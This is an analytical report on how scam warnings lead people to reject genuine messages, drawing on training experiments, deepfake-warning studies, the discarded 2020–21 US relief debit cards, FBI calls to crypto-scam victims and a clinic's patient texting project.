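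AI can also help train people to spot scams. In *ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026), language models played a scammer and the scammer's target, while the participant advised the target and answered quiz questions. People who did both recognised scams 8% better than a control group and were not significantly worse at recognising genuine conversations. But the study had only 150 people across four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest rise in distrust.

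### Why the results differ

The three studies that asked people to sort genuine messages from fakes can be compared. In each pair of figures, the first is for people without the training and the second for those with it.

| Study | Training | Test | Fakes spotted | Genuine messages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubilay and colleagues | Tips | At once | 69%, 77% | 71%, 62% |
| Alberts and colleagues | List of signs | At once | 67%, 80% | 63%, 54% |
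| Alberts and colleagues | List of signs, then practice on three scams | At once | 67%, 81% | 63%, 46% |
| Robb and Wendel | Written tips | Days later | 68%, 69% | 67%, 65% |
| Robb and Wendel | Practice with feedback on three scams and three genuine messages | Days later | 68%, 74% | 67%, 75% |

The result in the last row is probably better because Robb and Wendel's training included genuine messages. Their participants learned what a real Social Security email looks like and were told when they had wrongly doubted one. Practice alone does not explain the result, because the UCLA participants practised too and became more suspicious than anyone else. They had practised finding faults in emails that all had faults, and then found faults in genuine ones.

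The studies differ in other ways that could matter. The Kenyan researchers used text messages, which offer fewer clues than emails, and Robb and Wendel's training did not help with texts either. The Kenyan messages were also unusually hard to classify, and the tips made people reject more genuine messages only among the difficult ones.

Timing may also matter. The Kenyan and UCLA participants took their tests within minutes of the training, while the written tips that Robb and Wendel tested days later had no effect in either direction. The extra caution from a single set of tips may wear off within days, but repeated warnings might sustain it. The closest test of repetition is Burke and colleagues' single reminder, which produced no lasting reluctance, but people now hear far more than two warnings, from their bank, the news and their children.

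An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving people the same training with and without genuine examples and testing them after the same delays. If the genuine examples make the difference, agencies could easily add them to their campaigns. But scammers could copy any example an agency published, so the lesson would have to cover things that are hard to fake, such as the address a link leads to.

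### Warnings about deepfakes

A deepfake is a recording that AI has made or altered to show something that never happened. Warnings about deepfakes could make people doubt genuine recordings, just as scam tips make them doubt genuine texts. Most experiments on this use video, and their results are mixed.

People are poor at finding deepfakes even when they know to look. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British study in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake. If people cannot see the difference, a warning can't do much to help them detect fakes, and any effect it has is likely to be on how cautious they are.

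Warnings do not always raise caution, however. For a master's dissertation called *Deepfakes*, 163 people judged eight real and eight fake videos, and some participants saw warnings on four of the fakes. The warnings neither improved accuracy nor made people doubt the real videos. Participants tended to call videos real, the opposite of the bias in the UCLA study. But these warnings labelled particular fakes, while what people hear about phone scams is closer to a campaign telling them that any voice or video could be fake.

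General lessons may have a larger side effect. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of teaching people about generative AI, cites earlier research in which some of the most widely used measures against misinformation reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism. Seeing convincing fakes may have a similar effect. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Is Not Believing* that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones.

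Falsely calling a genuine recording a deepfake can also discredit it, as Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found, although the claim did not directly lower trust in the media. A cautious son who tells his mother that a real voicemail from her clinic "sounds like AI" might discredit it in the same way, though these studies didn't test that. Accurate warnings don't always protect people from fakes. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), deepfakes still influenced people who believed the warning and knew that the video was fake.

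These experiments do not show that deepfake warnings make people refuse genuine calls, because participants judged videos of strangers and lost nothing if they were wrong. In the missing experiment, researchers would warn some people about voice cloning and then have a real clinic or relative call them.

### Official messages that look like scams

The Kenyan results suggest that some false alarms are the sender's fault. In 2022, Mentis and McDonald, who design online safety tools for older people, described an American example. The Social Security Administration had emailed its blog subscribers to explain how to see their benefit statements online. The email alarmed older people because they had been taught that the agency never sends emails.

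One of the fakes in Robb and Wendel's test, like one of the genuine emails, invited people to review their Social Security statement. About a third of untrained people believed the fake. Because the two requests were nearly the same, a reader who judged by topic would get one of them wrong. The sender's address was a better clue, since the genuine Social Security emails in the test came from the agency's own government domain.

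Mentis and McDonald blame how organisations such as AARP teach online safety. They argue that dramatic stories about particular scams frighten people and leave them comparing every message with a list of scam plots. But their own advice is to "simply ignore unsolicited outreach altogether", particularly from organisations the person doesn't deal with. People who followed it would avoid many scams, but they would also miss a first call from a benefits office or a charity. They might still have opened the Social Security email, because its readers had signed up for the blog.

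The "Never Ever" campaign of June 2026 is more careful. According to the FTC, nobody from the government will ever tell people to move their money to protect it, threaten to suspend their benefits unless they pay immediately, or demand payment by gift card, cryptocurrency, wire transfer or payment app. All three rules are about what a caller asks for, so a genuine official who rings about a missing form breaks none of them. Anyone who remembers the rules exactly can still take that call, but some people may remember only "never" and "government" and refuse it.

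Earlier official advice was broader. In *Who's Really Calling?*, the Administration for Community Living, a US agency for older and disabled people, told people that no genuine official will phone them unexpectedly to request their Social Security number. The advice protects people from identity theft, but it makes it harder for a benefits office to confirm who has answered, which it must do before discussing a case. If the office has no other way to confirm this, it has to ask the person to call back.

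The campaign's material is slightly inconsistent. The Elder Justice Coordinating Council, the group of federal agencies behind it, tells people not to click links or ring numbers in unexpected messages, and to contact the organisation through details they already know are real. Yet the sample social media posts it offers supporters include a web address. This is a minor fault, since a post from a friend is less suspicious than a text from a stranger, but the address would be easy to leave out.

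Kubilay and colleagues recommend that official messages avoid the features that scam-awareness campaigns warn about. An agency could leave out links and tell people to log in as usual or call the number on their benefit card. This would help people who already have an account or a card, but first-time applicants may have neither.

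## US relief payment cards thrown away as junk mail, 2020 to 2021

People in the tests lost almost nothing when they rejected a genuine message. In 2020 and 2021, some Americans made the same mistake and threw away hundreds of dollars in relief money, because the US government had sent it on debit cards that looked like junk mail.

A coronavirus relief law of March 2020 gave most adults up to $1,200, and parents up to $500 more for each child. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, paid most people by bank transfer and planned to post cheques to the rest. The Treasury could process only a limited number of cheques a week, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *CARES Act Pre Paid Debit Cards FAQ*, so it also put some payments on prepaid Visa cards.

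The Treasury Department's *Treasury is Delivering Millions of Economic Impact Payments by Prepaid Debit Card* (2020) announced nearly 4 million cards on 18 May. In *U.S. Stimulus Payments* (2020), the payments analyst Brian Riley gives a later count of 3.6 million cards holding $5.42 billion, or about $1,500 each.

### The plain envelope

The cards came in a plain white envelope from "Money Network Cardholder Services" in Omaha, Nebraska. Money Network managed the cards for the Treasury, but few recipients are likely to have known that. The card had Visa's name on the front and that of the issuer, MetaBank, on the back. According to Partridge's *EIP cards made fraud easier*, the only item that looked official was a slip a third of a page long.

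To activate the card, recipients had to call a number in the envelope and enter much of their Social Security number. In a letter to the Treasury on 28 May, Congressman John Lewis and other House Democrats said all this was leading many people to believe the cards were junk mail or a scam. Cautious people had good reason to stop when asked for their Social Security number, since advice on avoiding scams tells people to guard it.

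Some people had also just been warned that criminals were after relief payments. Consumers' Checkbook's *Is the Government Really Mailing Out Visa Debit Cards Loaded with Stimulus* notes that the magazine had told its readers this a few weeks earlier.

Recipients doubted the cards for different reasons. Salon (2020) reported that one man shredded his because he assumed it was an unwanted financial offer. An accountant told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Got a $1,200 stimulus debit card in the mail?*) that a client had shredded a $1,200 card, thinking it was a scam. A woman in TurnTo23's *It's not a scam* was suspicious partly because the card had her name right and her husband's wrong. In a letter archived by Vote Smart, Vermont's members of Congress complained about similar errors for married couples with different surnames.

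### Who received the cards

The Treasury picked people to receive cards if the IRS did not have their bank details and their tax returns had gone through one of two processing centres. The audits give no breakdown of these people by income or age, so the selection rules are the only guide to who they were.

Missing bank details suggest that many card recipients were poor. CWLA's *Help Non Filers Get Their Stimulus Treasury Re Sends 44000 EBT Cards* (2020) cites research in which 30% of Hispanic and Black families with incomes up to $30,000 had no bank account, compared with 11% of white families with similar incomes. But many people with bank accounts have never given the IRS their account numbers, and single people earning up to $75,000 qualified for the full payment.

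Everyone sent a card in the first batch had filed a tax return, which left out many of the poorest Americans, as well as retired people who live on Social Security and don't need to file. GAO's *Stimulus Checks* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, found that people who don't file returns, homeless people and families with mixed immigration status were among those likely to have trouble getting payments on time. Their difficulties were mostly separate from the problem with the cards.

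### The reminder letters

According to CWLA, the Treasury told Lewis that people had activated 73% of the cards by 19 June 2020. That leaves about 970,000 not activated. The Treasury had also replaced 44,000 cards that people had lost or thrown away.

Letters began going out on 2 July 2020 to people who had not activated their cards. The new envelope carried the Treasury's name and the words "Not a bill or an advertisement". Heavy (2020), citing Forbes, put the number of unused cards in July at roughly 800,000. The letter explained how to get a replacement, and Arizent's *IRS will waive fee for replacing discarded stimulus payment cards* reported that the first replacement would be free. Anyone who lost the replacement had to pay $7.50 for another.

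The FTC described the letters on its consumer website, and the National Consumer Law Center (2020) confirmed that they were genuine but warned that scammers might copy them. AARP's *Have You Activated Your Stimulus Debit Card?* passed on the centre's advice that a letter with the wrong phone number was probably a scam. That is a good test, but only for someone who has seen the right number elsewhere.

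In *Treasury Department sends letters reminding people to activate stimulus debit cards*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser replied to a reader who had called the helpline and hung up, worried that it was a telemarketing scheme or a scam.

By late August, people had activated about 92% of the cards, a Treasury official told Forbes. That left about 290,000 unused, so roughly half a million people had activated theirs since the letters went out. Some of them would have done so without a reminder. If the June and July figures are comparable, about 170,000 people had activated their cards in the weeks before the letters.

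### A better envelope

The Treasury used the new design again for the second round of payments, worth up to $600 per person. The redesign had removed some of the features that made the first cards look fake. The Treasury began mailing the second-round cards in early January 2021, to about 8 million people, according to TurnTo23's *8 million Americans to receive stimulus checks via debit card*.

| Feature | First round, May 2020 | Second round, January 2021 |
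|---|---|---|
| Sender on the envelope | "Money Network Cardholder Services" | "Economic Impact Payment Card" |
| Treasury seal on the envelope | No | Yes |
| Notice that it is not an advertisement | No | Yes |
| Names on the card | Visa and MetaBank | Visa and MetaBank |
| How to activate it | Ring a number and enter part of a Social Security number | The same |

The remaining problems were harder to fix by changing what was printed on the envelope, because scammers can copy a seal and some recipients knew this. Floyd Ingraham of Boise, Idaho, thought the envelope was an unusually good fake, but retrieved it from the recycling after reading in the newspaper that it was real. East Idaho News' *Some people accidentally threw away stimulus envelopes* describes his case and that of Emma Cruse, who also thought her envelope was a scam and did not get it back. The state attorney general's office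 received more than 50 calls about the cards in a week.

The Ingrahams had received their first payment by bank transfer and expected the second to come the same way. The IRS's *Economic Impact Payment Information Center* warned that the method might change between rounds, but people had to read the page to see this.

In California, Pete Oringer nearly threw his card away and complained that nothing on it showed it was authentic. *I almost threw it away* (Times-Standard, 2021) also quotes a local bank employee who had doubted the card himself when he first saw it, and who advised people to take theirs to a bank before calling the number. The advice is sensible but least useful to people without a bank account, who were among the most likely to get a card.

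Some official advice was also muddled. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Economic Impact Payments are coming as prepaid debit cards* sent people to the card's own website for details, but further down it told them to protect themselves from scams by relying only on the websites of the IRS and the Taxpayer Advocate Service.

### How many cards stayed unused

TIGTA's *Processing of Recovery Rebate Credit Claims During the 2021 Filing Season* (2022), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectors, counted 527,443 first- and second-round cards that nobody had activated by 5 September 2021. These cards made up about 4.5% of those sent in the two rounds and held nearly $483.8 million, an average of about $917 each.

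The audit does not split the 527,443 unused cards by round. At most about 290,000 of them could have come from the first round, because that is how many were still unused in August 2020. The second round therefore accounts for between about 237,000 and 527,443, or 3% to 7% of its 8 million cards.

The audit also reports that people activated 505,697 second-round cards in March 2021, after the Treasury sent another batch of letters. Together with the 237,000, this means at least 9% of second-round cards were still unused at the start of that month.

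| Round | Cards sent | Unused before the reminder | Unused at the latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 million | About 22%, after about six weeks | About 8%, August 2020 |
| Second | 8 million | At least 9%, after about two months | 3% to 7%, September 2021 |
| Third | 4.7 million | No figure | 4%, September 2021 |

The third-round figure is based on the 189,370 unused cards reported in TIGTA's *American Rescue Plan Act* (2022). The redesign may have helped, since fewer second-round cards seem to have been unused before the reminder. But those recipients had more time to activate their cards, which had been in the news for months. The March surge may also have happened because Congress approved the third round of payments that month, giving people a new reason to look for the earlier ones.

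The $483.8 million on unused cards is about 60% of what Americans reported losing to government impersonators in 2025. But that money still belonged to the cardholders, and not all of them had mistaken the cards for scams and thrown them away.

### Distrusted, lost or unwanted

TIGTA's *Implementation of Economic Impact Payments* (2021) says the IRS planned to reissue about 2 million second-round payments as cheques. The recipients included people who had tried to activate their cards but could not pass the identity check, and others whose bank transfers had bounced. The audit also found that the IRS had sent nearly 2.2 million first-round payments to people its own records listed as dead, and some of those probably went out on cards.

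Some people had other reasons for not using their cards. One Idaho couple had already received their second payment by bank transfer when a card also arrived, and they didn't use it because they didn't think they were entitled to it. The IRS suggested that some people were saving their cards for later.

Not everyone who discarded a card feared fraud. Rodney Shown, also of Boise, mistook his for a credit card offer. He would have missed the payment even if scams did not exist, so his case, unlike Cruse's, was not refusal harm. The Congressional Research Service (2020) and the Treasury Department's *Treasury to Work to Ensure Families Get Access to Economic Impact Payments* (2021) both mention people discarding cards by mistake, but neither counts how many suspected a scam.

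Tax returns provide the best evidence that people were not simply saving their cards. The IRS refused claims worth $77.8 million from 75,395 taxpayers who, according to its records, had already received the money on a card but had not activated it by 30 May 2021. Since they were trying to claim the payment, most had probably lost the card, thrown it away or never received it. The Treasury had sent them the March reminder, but 72% still had not activated their cards by the end of July.

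So the number of cards that people rejected as scams was below half a million after the reminders, and possibly far below. It was certainly higher before the reminders, because some people who later activated a card or asked for a replacement had first thought it was fake.

AI had no part in this, since the cards went out before ChatGPT existed and before voice cloning was in wide use. Junk mail, human scammers and well-meant warnings were enough to make people doubt a genuine payment. If a researcher now found that 5% of people ignored a similar card, she could not attribute that to AI without showing that the figure used to be lower. The cards are a poor baseline for phone calls, though, because someone unsure about an envelope can put it on a pile, as Oringer did, and look into it later, while a caller wants an answer immediately.

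### Getting the money back

For most people the mistake caused a delay rather than a loss, because the money stayed on the card and the Treasury kept writing to them. But people who had thrown the card away had to do most of the work of recovering the money. If the IRS had refused their tax claim, they had to contact the IRS, which told them to ask MetaBank for a replacement card or a cheque. In March 2022, only about one in six callers who wanted to speak to someone at the IRS got through, after waiting 26 minutes on average.

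If the recipient did nothing, the money stayed on the card until the card expired, three years after issue. TIGTA wanted the IRS to treat an unactivated card like an undelivered cheque, by cancelling it and letting the person claim the money on a tax return. The IRS objected at first, then agreed in its formal response, but promised only to keep doing this for cards that recipients had returned or cancelled. That does not help people who never realised the card held money.

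A card issued in January 2021 expired in January 2024, leaving about four months to claim the money on a tax return. GOBankingRates' *Can Unclaimed Stimulus Payments Expire, and What Happens to the Money?* gives 17 May 2024 as the last day to claim the first two payments that way. In *2021 Recovery Rebate help with IRS in 2024*, a tax preparer posting as LizPS (2024) asked colleagues for help with a client whose unused $700 card had expired. The card company said the money had gone back to the IRS, and the preparer could not work out how to claim it. The audits' card counts stop in September 2021, so they do not show how much of the $483.8 million eventually reached its owners.

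California later sent 9.6 million relief cards between October 2022 and January 2023. According to Fox LA's *California Middle Class Tax Refund debit cards about to expire*, about 90% were active by 30 March 2026, which leaves roughly 960,000 inactive. The cards expired a month later, and the California Franchise Tax Board's *Middle Class Tax Refund Statistics* says that any money left on them goes back to the state. Anyone who had thrown their card away as a scam therefore lost the payment for good.

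## FBI calls to people in the middle of a scam

Since January 2024, FBI agents in Operation Level Up have contacted people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and tried to persuade them to stop. Someone who ignores the warning may send the criminals more money the same afternoon, whereas the money on an unused relief card stayed there for years.

### How the FBI finds and warns victims

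In a typical case, a stranger starts a friendly conversation by text, on social media or on a dating app, moves it to a private messaging service and later mentions an investment. The victim pays into what looks like a trading site, which shows large profits. An FBI official quoted in TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* calls this "a dummy account". When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion this way in 2025.

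According to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026), Level Up began as a joint project of the FBI's San Diego and Phoenix offices. Agents find victims through complaints to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. In WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*, a Baltimore television report, Special Agent David Paniwozik also mentions "sophisticated cyber techniques" but doesn't explain them. One victim's complaint can presumably lead agents to others who paid into the same site. FOX 26's *Operation Level Up* points out that victims don't always stop dealing with the scammers, so people who have already complained may need a warning too.

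Agents email first and then phone. Jason Merz, another Baltimore agent, had contacted about 60 victims and had even called people at work.

The FBI had notified more than 8,000 people by the time of its 2025 annual report. Of the 3,780 it notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were in a scam. Lehigh Valley Press' *FBI takes action to thwart crypto scams* (2025) gives a similar share, 76%, for the first 4,300 or so people notified. IC3 received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investments in 2025, about 16 for every person notified that year, though many complainants had presumably stopped paying.

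### What the savings figure means

The FBI also estimates how much money its warnings have saved. The table lists the annual report's total and four others. Of those four, Paniwozik gave the first, the law firm Orrick (2025) reported the second from Justice Department figures, and the last two come from the IRS release and a Justice Department (2026) announcement. The averages use the rounded totals.

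| Date of total | People notified | Estimated savings | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Over 5,000 | $318 million | $64,000 |
| June 2025 | 6,475 | Nearly $401 million | $62,000 |
| 2025 annual report | Over 8,000 | Over $500 million | $62,500 |
| April 2026 | Almost 9,000 | $562 million | $62,000 |
| November 2026 | Over 11,000 | Over $690 million | $63,000 |

The November figures belong to Operation Blackout, the FBI's wider campaign against scam centres, and probably include Level Up.

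Paniwozik described the savings as money that people "had planned to send". The estimate could be too high, because some of them might never have sent it. A bank might refuse to lend a woman the $400,000 she intends to borrow, for example, or her daughter might step in. The estimate could also be too low, because scammers who received the planned sum would probably have asked for more. It is unclear from the annual report whether the total leaves out people who kept paying after the warning.

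The total for 2025 is $225,871,319, or just under $60,000 per person. A figure that exact looks more like a sum of individual estimates than a total with gaps filled by a standard amount, although the average has barely moved in nearly two years. The average is plausible, at about half the average reported loss of $118,000 from cryptocurrency investment scams that year.

In the annual report's examples, calls from agents stopped a man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. Victims rarely recover what they have sent. Only one of the 60 people Merz contacted had got any money back, and the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, also reported that returns had been small. Cryptocurrency payments are instant and irreversible, so a warning has to arrive before the next payment to prevent further losses.

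Agents are also giving people terrible news. In 2025, they referred 38 of the people they notified, about one in a hundred, to a specialist for suicide intervention.

### The email to Karen

One victim, whom WMAR-2 News calls Karen, met her scammer on a Korean messaging app. After several weeks of chatting, the scammer casually mentioned doing well in cryptocurrency. Karen put in $2,000, watched it appear to multiply and kept investing. Then the FBI emailed her, saying, as she remembers it, that there was a lot of activity on her account and she was probably being scammed. She thought the email was a scam. In all, she put in more than $3 million and has recovered none of it.

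Her suspicion was reasonable, because the fake agency in the Rush experiment told people almost the same thing, that there was unusual activity on their file. The FBI could have made its email more convincing by naming the trading site and the dates of her payments, but the scammers who ran the site knew those details too.

The FBI emailed Karen before she had sent all the money, but WMAR-2 News does not report how much she had sent by then. The loss caused by her refusal could therefore be a small part of the $3 million or nearly all of it. It is also unclear from the story whether an agent ever reached her by phone, or whether she would have stopped if she had known the email was real.

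If a victim ignores the FBI, sends money and reports it, fraud statistics count the money as a loss to an investment scam, whereas they don't count a missed benefit at all. Here refusal harm turns into direct harm, and the $7.2 billion total doesn't show how much of the money victims lost after ignoring a warning.

Karen accepted a fake and rejected a genuine message, so her difficulty was more in telling real from fake than in being cautious. Advice to be warier of unexpected emails would have given her another reason to delete the FBI's email.

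### Checking that an agent is real

According to the Butler Eagle, real agents offer ways to confirm that they work for the FBI. They never ask for money, bank details or a move to private messaging, and they need only enough personal information to confirm who they are talking to. WMAR-2 News says that genuine FBI emails come from addresses ending in .gov, and advises anyone in doubt to call the local FBI field office or the police.

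Ringing the field office is a good way to check that a caller is from the FBI, if the person looks up the number herself. If she relies on a number the caller gives her, she is no better protected than the people who rang the fake task force. She also has to work out which office to call, whereas bank customers in Britain can ring one short number shared by the banks.

For someone who is sending money to an online investment, checking whether an FBI call is genuine is worthwhile even if genuine calls are very rare. By the FBI's estimates, a genuine warning is worth roughly $62,000. If only one in a thousand contacts from "the FBI" were genuine, checking each one would still be worth $62 on average. Someone with no such investment has much less to lose by hanging up. Official advice could therefore tell people to check any warning about an investment they are paying into. But most victims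 think their investment is real and may not see a reason to check.

The official advice is also easy to misremember. In July 2026, the FBI warned the public that IC3 never contacts people directly by phone or email, but that field office agents get in touch if they need more information. A victim who complains to IC3 and remembers only the first part may hang up on an agent who calls about her complaint.

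A successful check only confirms who is making contact, so Karen could have verified that the email came from the FBI and still thought the FBI was wrong about her investment.

### Distrust of officials or trust in the scammer

Victims may reject a warning because they distrust anyone who claims to be an official, or because they already trust the scammer. Distrust of officials alone would not stop them from believing a relative's warning, but trust in the scammer would, especially in scams that build up a relationship over weeks.

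*I Don't Think It's a Scam* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to sort 13,082 posts from Reddit and 3,933 from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum site, about scams on older people. Of the 3,979 Reddit posts that recorded how the older person reacted to a warning, 2,705 (68%) described someone who resisted or stayed involved with the scammer. On Tieba, older people still believed the scam in 41.9% of the 1,057 posts in which someone had confronted them.

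The Reddit results differed greatly by type of scam.

| Type of scam | Posts recording a reaction | Older person resisted or stayed involved |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1,534 | 90.7% |
| Investment | 747 | 86.3% |
| Posing as an organisation or authority | 664 | 31.5% |
| Phishing or account takeover | 648 | 28.2% |

This pattern supports the second explanation. The warnings came mostly from families, whom the older people had no reason to mistake for impostors. The grandfather whose words gave the study its title ignored the police as well as his family. But he did not distrust every institution. He cited his bank's alerts about small withdrawals as a reason to think nothing was wrong.

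The 68% is almost certainly too high for families in general. The Reddit posts came from nine forums, including ones for scams, legal advice and ageing parents, where people go when they need help. A son who talked his father out of a scam in one conversation would have had little reason to post. About 70% of the posts recorded no reaction. The models' coding of reactions agreed poorly with human coding in an early check but well in a later check of 1,000 posts.

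Selection may explain some of the gap between types of scam, but it is less likely to explain all of it. About a third of the Reddit posts described attempts in which nobody lost money, and relatives reported stopping phishing and authority scams before any loss far more often than romance or investment scams. A warning is easy to accept before sending anything, but someone in the middle of an investment scam has to admit that their savings are gone while the screen still shows a profit. One grandfather pointed to a big increase in his investment as evidence that it was genuine. Apparent trust in the scammer may partly be reluctance to accept the loss, and the study cannot separate the two.

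Some people also distrust official messages without any scammer's influence. About half of the untrained group in Robb and Wendel's experiment called a real Social Security letter fake. Such distrust probably explains why Karen dismissed the email. Other victims keep paying after a relative has told them the truth, probably because they trust the scammer. If both explanations are right, agents first have to prove who they are and then persuade the victim that her investment is worthless.

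The FBI could find out how often each step fails by counting the people who ignored the email, those who hung up, and those who confirmed the agent's identity but kept paying. The annual report counts only the people notified. Its 78% figure is the share who did not know about the scam, not the share who refused to believe the FBI.

### What victims do next

Parti and Tahir, cited by Wang and colleagues, found in interviews that embarrassment and shame discouraged some older Americans from reporting fraud. The Justice Department cites a Gallup finding that nearly three in four scam victims suffered some harm to their mental health or wellbeing.

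Scams also damage families. On Reddit, 23.6% of posts about repeated or ongoing scams described broken family relationships, compared with 4.3% of posts about a single incident. A woman who has fallen out with her children has lost the people most likely to help her check a call.

Some victims in the forum posts kept trusting new scammers, although one might expect being scammed to make them more suspicious even of genuine callers. A grandchild on Tieba had reported several sellers of dubious health products and recovered more than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The grandfather agreed that those sellers were scammers but insisted that the next one was honest. A 72-year-old man on Reddit had dealt with more than 50 scammers over six years. Of the Reddit posts that stated whether the scam was a single event, 48.7% described repeated or ongoing fraud.

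These posts overrepresent victims who keep trusting people, because children have less reason to ask a forum for help when their mother has stopped answering her phone, even if she is missing calls from her clinic. The forum data also don't follow the same people from before a scam until well after it, which would be necessary to measure how victims change.

Being refused help by the authorities could also make victims less willing to believe an agent who later calls to offer it. Among the Reddit posts that mentioned police or government agencies and gave an outcome, Wang and colleagues coded 63% as "Declined to help".

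### Scammers who pose as rescuers

Karen and Michael, a man in the same report who lost $50,000, later heard from recovery scammers, who promised to get their money back. Victims of these scams reported $1.4 billion in losses in 2025, but some of that may have gone to the earlier scammers, so the recovery scammers' share is unknown. People aged 60 and over filed 2,529 of the 10,516 complaints, more than any other age group.

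Some fake rescuers pretend to be from the FBI. In its July 2026 warning, the bureau described victims who told their scammers they would report them to IC3. A supposed FBI agent then contacted them on Facebook Messenger and sent a link for "updating" their complaint. The FBI (2025) had already warned about fake copies of its complaint website.

In another version, scammers post AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader urging victims to file complaints on a copy of the IC3 site. Victims enter their name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, then see a message saying that someone will be in touch. This gives criminals a list of people who have lost money and are expecting a call from the FBI.

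The FBI's *Increase in Companies Falsely Claiming an Ability to Recover Funds* says that police never charge victims for an investigation, and advises people to check with their local field office if someone claims to work with the FBI. The fee rule would not expose the fake form, which asks only for information. Calling the field office would help people identify both a fake rescuer and a real agent.

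### How much of this is due to AI

The videos are the clearest link to AI in these cases, because they imitate the agency whose warnings victims need to believe. But the FBI's warning does not give the number of people who saw them, and there appears to be no evidence that anyone who did later refused a real agent. Karen doesn't mention AI in her account. She could have doubted the email simply because criminals have long posed as officials.

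AI may matter more in the original scam. IC3 tagged 4,356 of the 72,984 investment complaints in 2025 as AI-related, about 6%, though the tag can miss cases. People still do much of the work, including trafficking victims whom criminal groups in Southeast Asia force to run the scams. An FBI official in KOAA's *Crypto balances skyrocketed but cashing out was impossible* expects that chatbots will soon be able to run much of the process.

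Automating conversation would help scammers most in frauds that take weeks of friendly messages, where victims also most often reject warnings. Two such frauds make up a growing share of Reddit posts about scams on older people. Between 2021 and 2025, investment scams rose from 6% to 15% of each year's posts, and romance scams from 10% to 19%. Wang and colleagues do not attribute the rise to AI. If these scams are also rising among older people generally, more of them will reject warnings from the FBI, even if the public grows no more suspicious of officials.

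## Text messages from a clinic to 12,381 low-income patients

The FBI's published figures leave out the people who ignored its warnings. A clinic in western New York did count such people, and found that about nine in ten patients ignored its texts offering free help. It is much harder to tell how many of them suspected a scam.

Fiscella and Sanders (2026), in *The Role of Trust in Text Messaging for Promoting Patient Portal Activation*, describe a texting project they ran at a primary care practice with about 50,000 patients. The practice uses MyChart, an online portal where patients can see their medical records. In February 2025 it began texting 12,381 adults who lived in low-income areas or had Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Patients got the messages twice over three weeks, in English only. When they replied, software chose the next message from a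 fixed script and, depending on their answers, offered help with joining the portal, getting a free smartphone through the federal Lifeline programme, or finding cheap home internet.

Fiscella and Sanders wanted to text from the practice's own phone number, but they had to use one belonging to the company that ran the texting. Phone companies in the US generally expect automated texts to come from registered numbers on such a company's system. So patients did not know the number, and the practice had done little to tell them to expect it. The first message named the practice, described it as "piloting text messages to share important information", and explained how to opt out, but did not mention what the practice was offering.

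Some of the later messages looked even more like a scam, including one with a link for requesting a MyChart username or password. The tips in the Kenyan experiment warned people about unknown senders and requests for passwords, so a patient who had learned them would have had good reason to delete the texts.

Of the 12,381 patients, 1,140 (9.2%) replied, including 481 (3.9%) who only texted "STOP", which ended all further messages. The other 659 answered at least one question, and 469 of them later filled in a survey that offered a chance to win $100. Most respondents liked the texts and 85% called the information useful, but 71 (15.1%) said they did not trust the messages.

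Distrust was about twice as common among people without a portal account, who were also much less likely to complete the survey.

| | Active portal account | No confirmed active account |
|---|---|---|
| Patients texted | 9,384 | 2,997 |
| Completed the survey | 424 (4.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Did not trust the texts | 59 (13.9%) | 12 (27%) |

The 27% is only 12 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 41%. Both percentages leave out anyone who distrusted the texts enough to ignore them. Fiscella and Sanders think it plausible that distrust was more common among the people who never replied. But the 71 people who distrusted the texts had all replied to one and then followed a link in another, so distrust does not always lead to refusal.

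### The 71% figure

The project's headline result is more cheerful. According to the abstract, 71% of patients without a portal account activated one after the texts.

The 71% figure covers only the 45 survey respondents who had no account at the start. The paper's text gives the number who activated one as 33, which would be 73%, but its table adds up to 32, which matches both the 71% and the reported P value of .007.

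The study had no control group, so Fiscella and Sanders compared the 71% with an assumed rate of 50%. They based that rate on projects where staff helped patients in person or by phone and got about 60% to enrol. The test shows that if the survey were repeated with people similar to these 45, more than half would probably have activated an account. The test can't show how many would have done so without the texts, and people who answer texts about a portal are likely to be keener to join it than people who don't.

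The list of who had an account was also out of date. It came from December 2023, about 14 months before the first text, so some of the 45 may have joined in between. Fiscella and Sanders found that overall enrolment had risen by only 2% to 3%, but among the 12,381 patients that would be roughly 190 to 370 people, depending on how they calculated it, many times more than 32. People with accounts were also more likely to reply, so patients who had joined on their own could easily be overrepresented among the 45.

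The 32 activations are about 1% of the 2,997 patients who had no confirmed account. Others may have activated an account without answering the survey, and the practice could count them from its own records.

The patients who ignored the texts missed something useful. About a third of the survey respondents had never heard of the Lifeline phones, and another 16% wanted one but had not applied.

### Why people don't reply

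Some of the 11,241 patients who never replied probably had reasons other than suspecting a scam. Three-quarters of the patients texted already had a portal account and so had less reason to answer. Others may have changed their number, been unable to read English, or seen the message at work and forgotten it.

Researchers in Kenya learned more by phoning people who had not replied. Gonsalves, Njeri and colleagues (2019), in *Research and Implementation Lessons Learned*, describe a 2018 trial of texts about sexual health for people aged 18 to 24. Participants had agreed to take part in a face-to-face interview, and the first text, a question about their preferred language, was due the next day. Of the 424 people who should have received it, about 243 had not answered three weeks after enrolment began. The team later phoned 231 people who still had not replied and reached 136.

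| Reason for not replying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shared phone | 32 | 24% |
| Thought the text was a scam or spam | 30 | 22% |
| Confused about how to respond | 27 | 20% |
| Technical problem | 24 | 18% |
| Too busy or not interested | 11 | 8% |
| Other | 12 | 9% |

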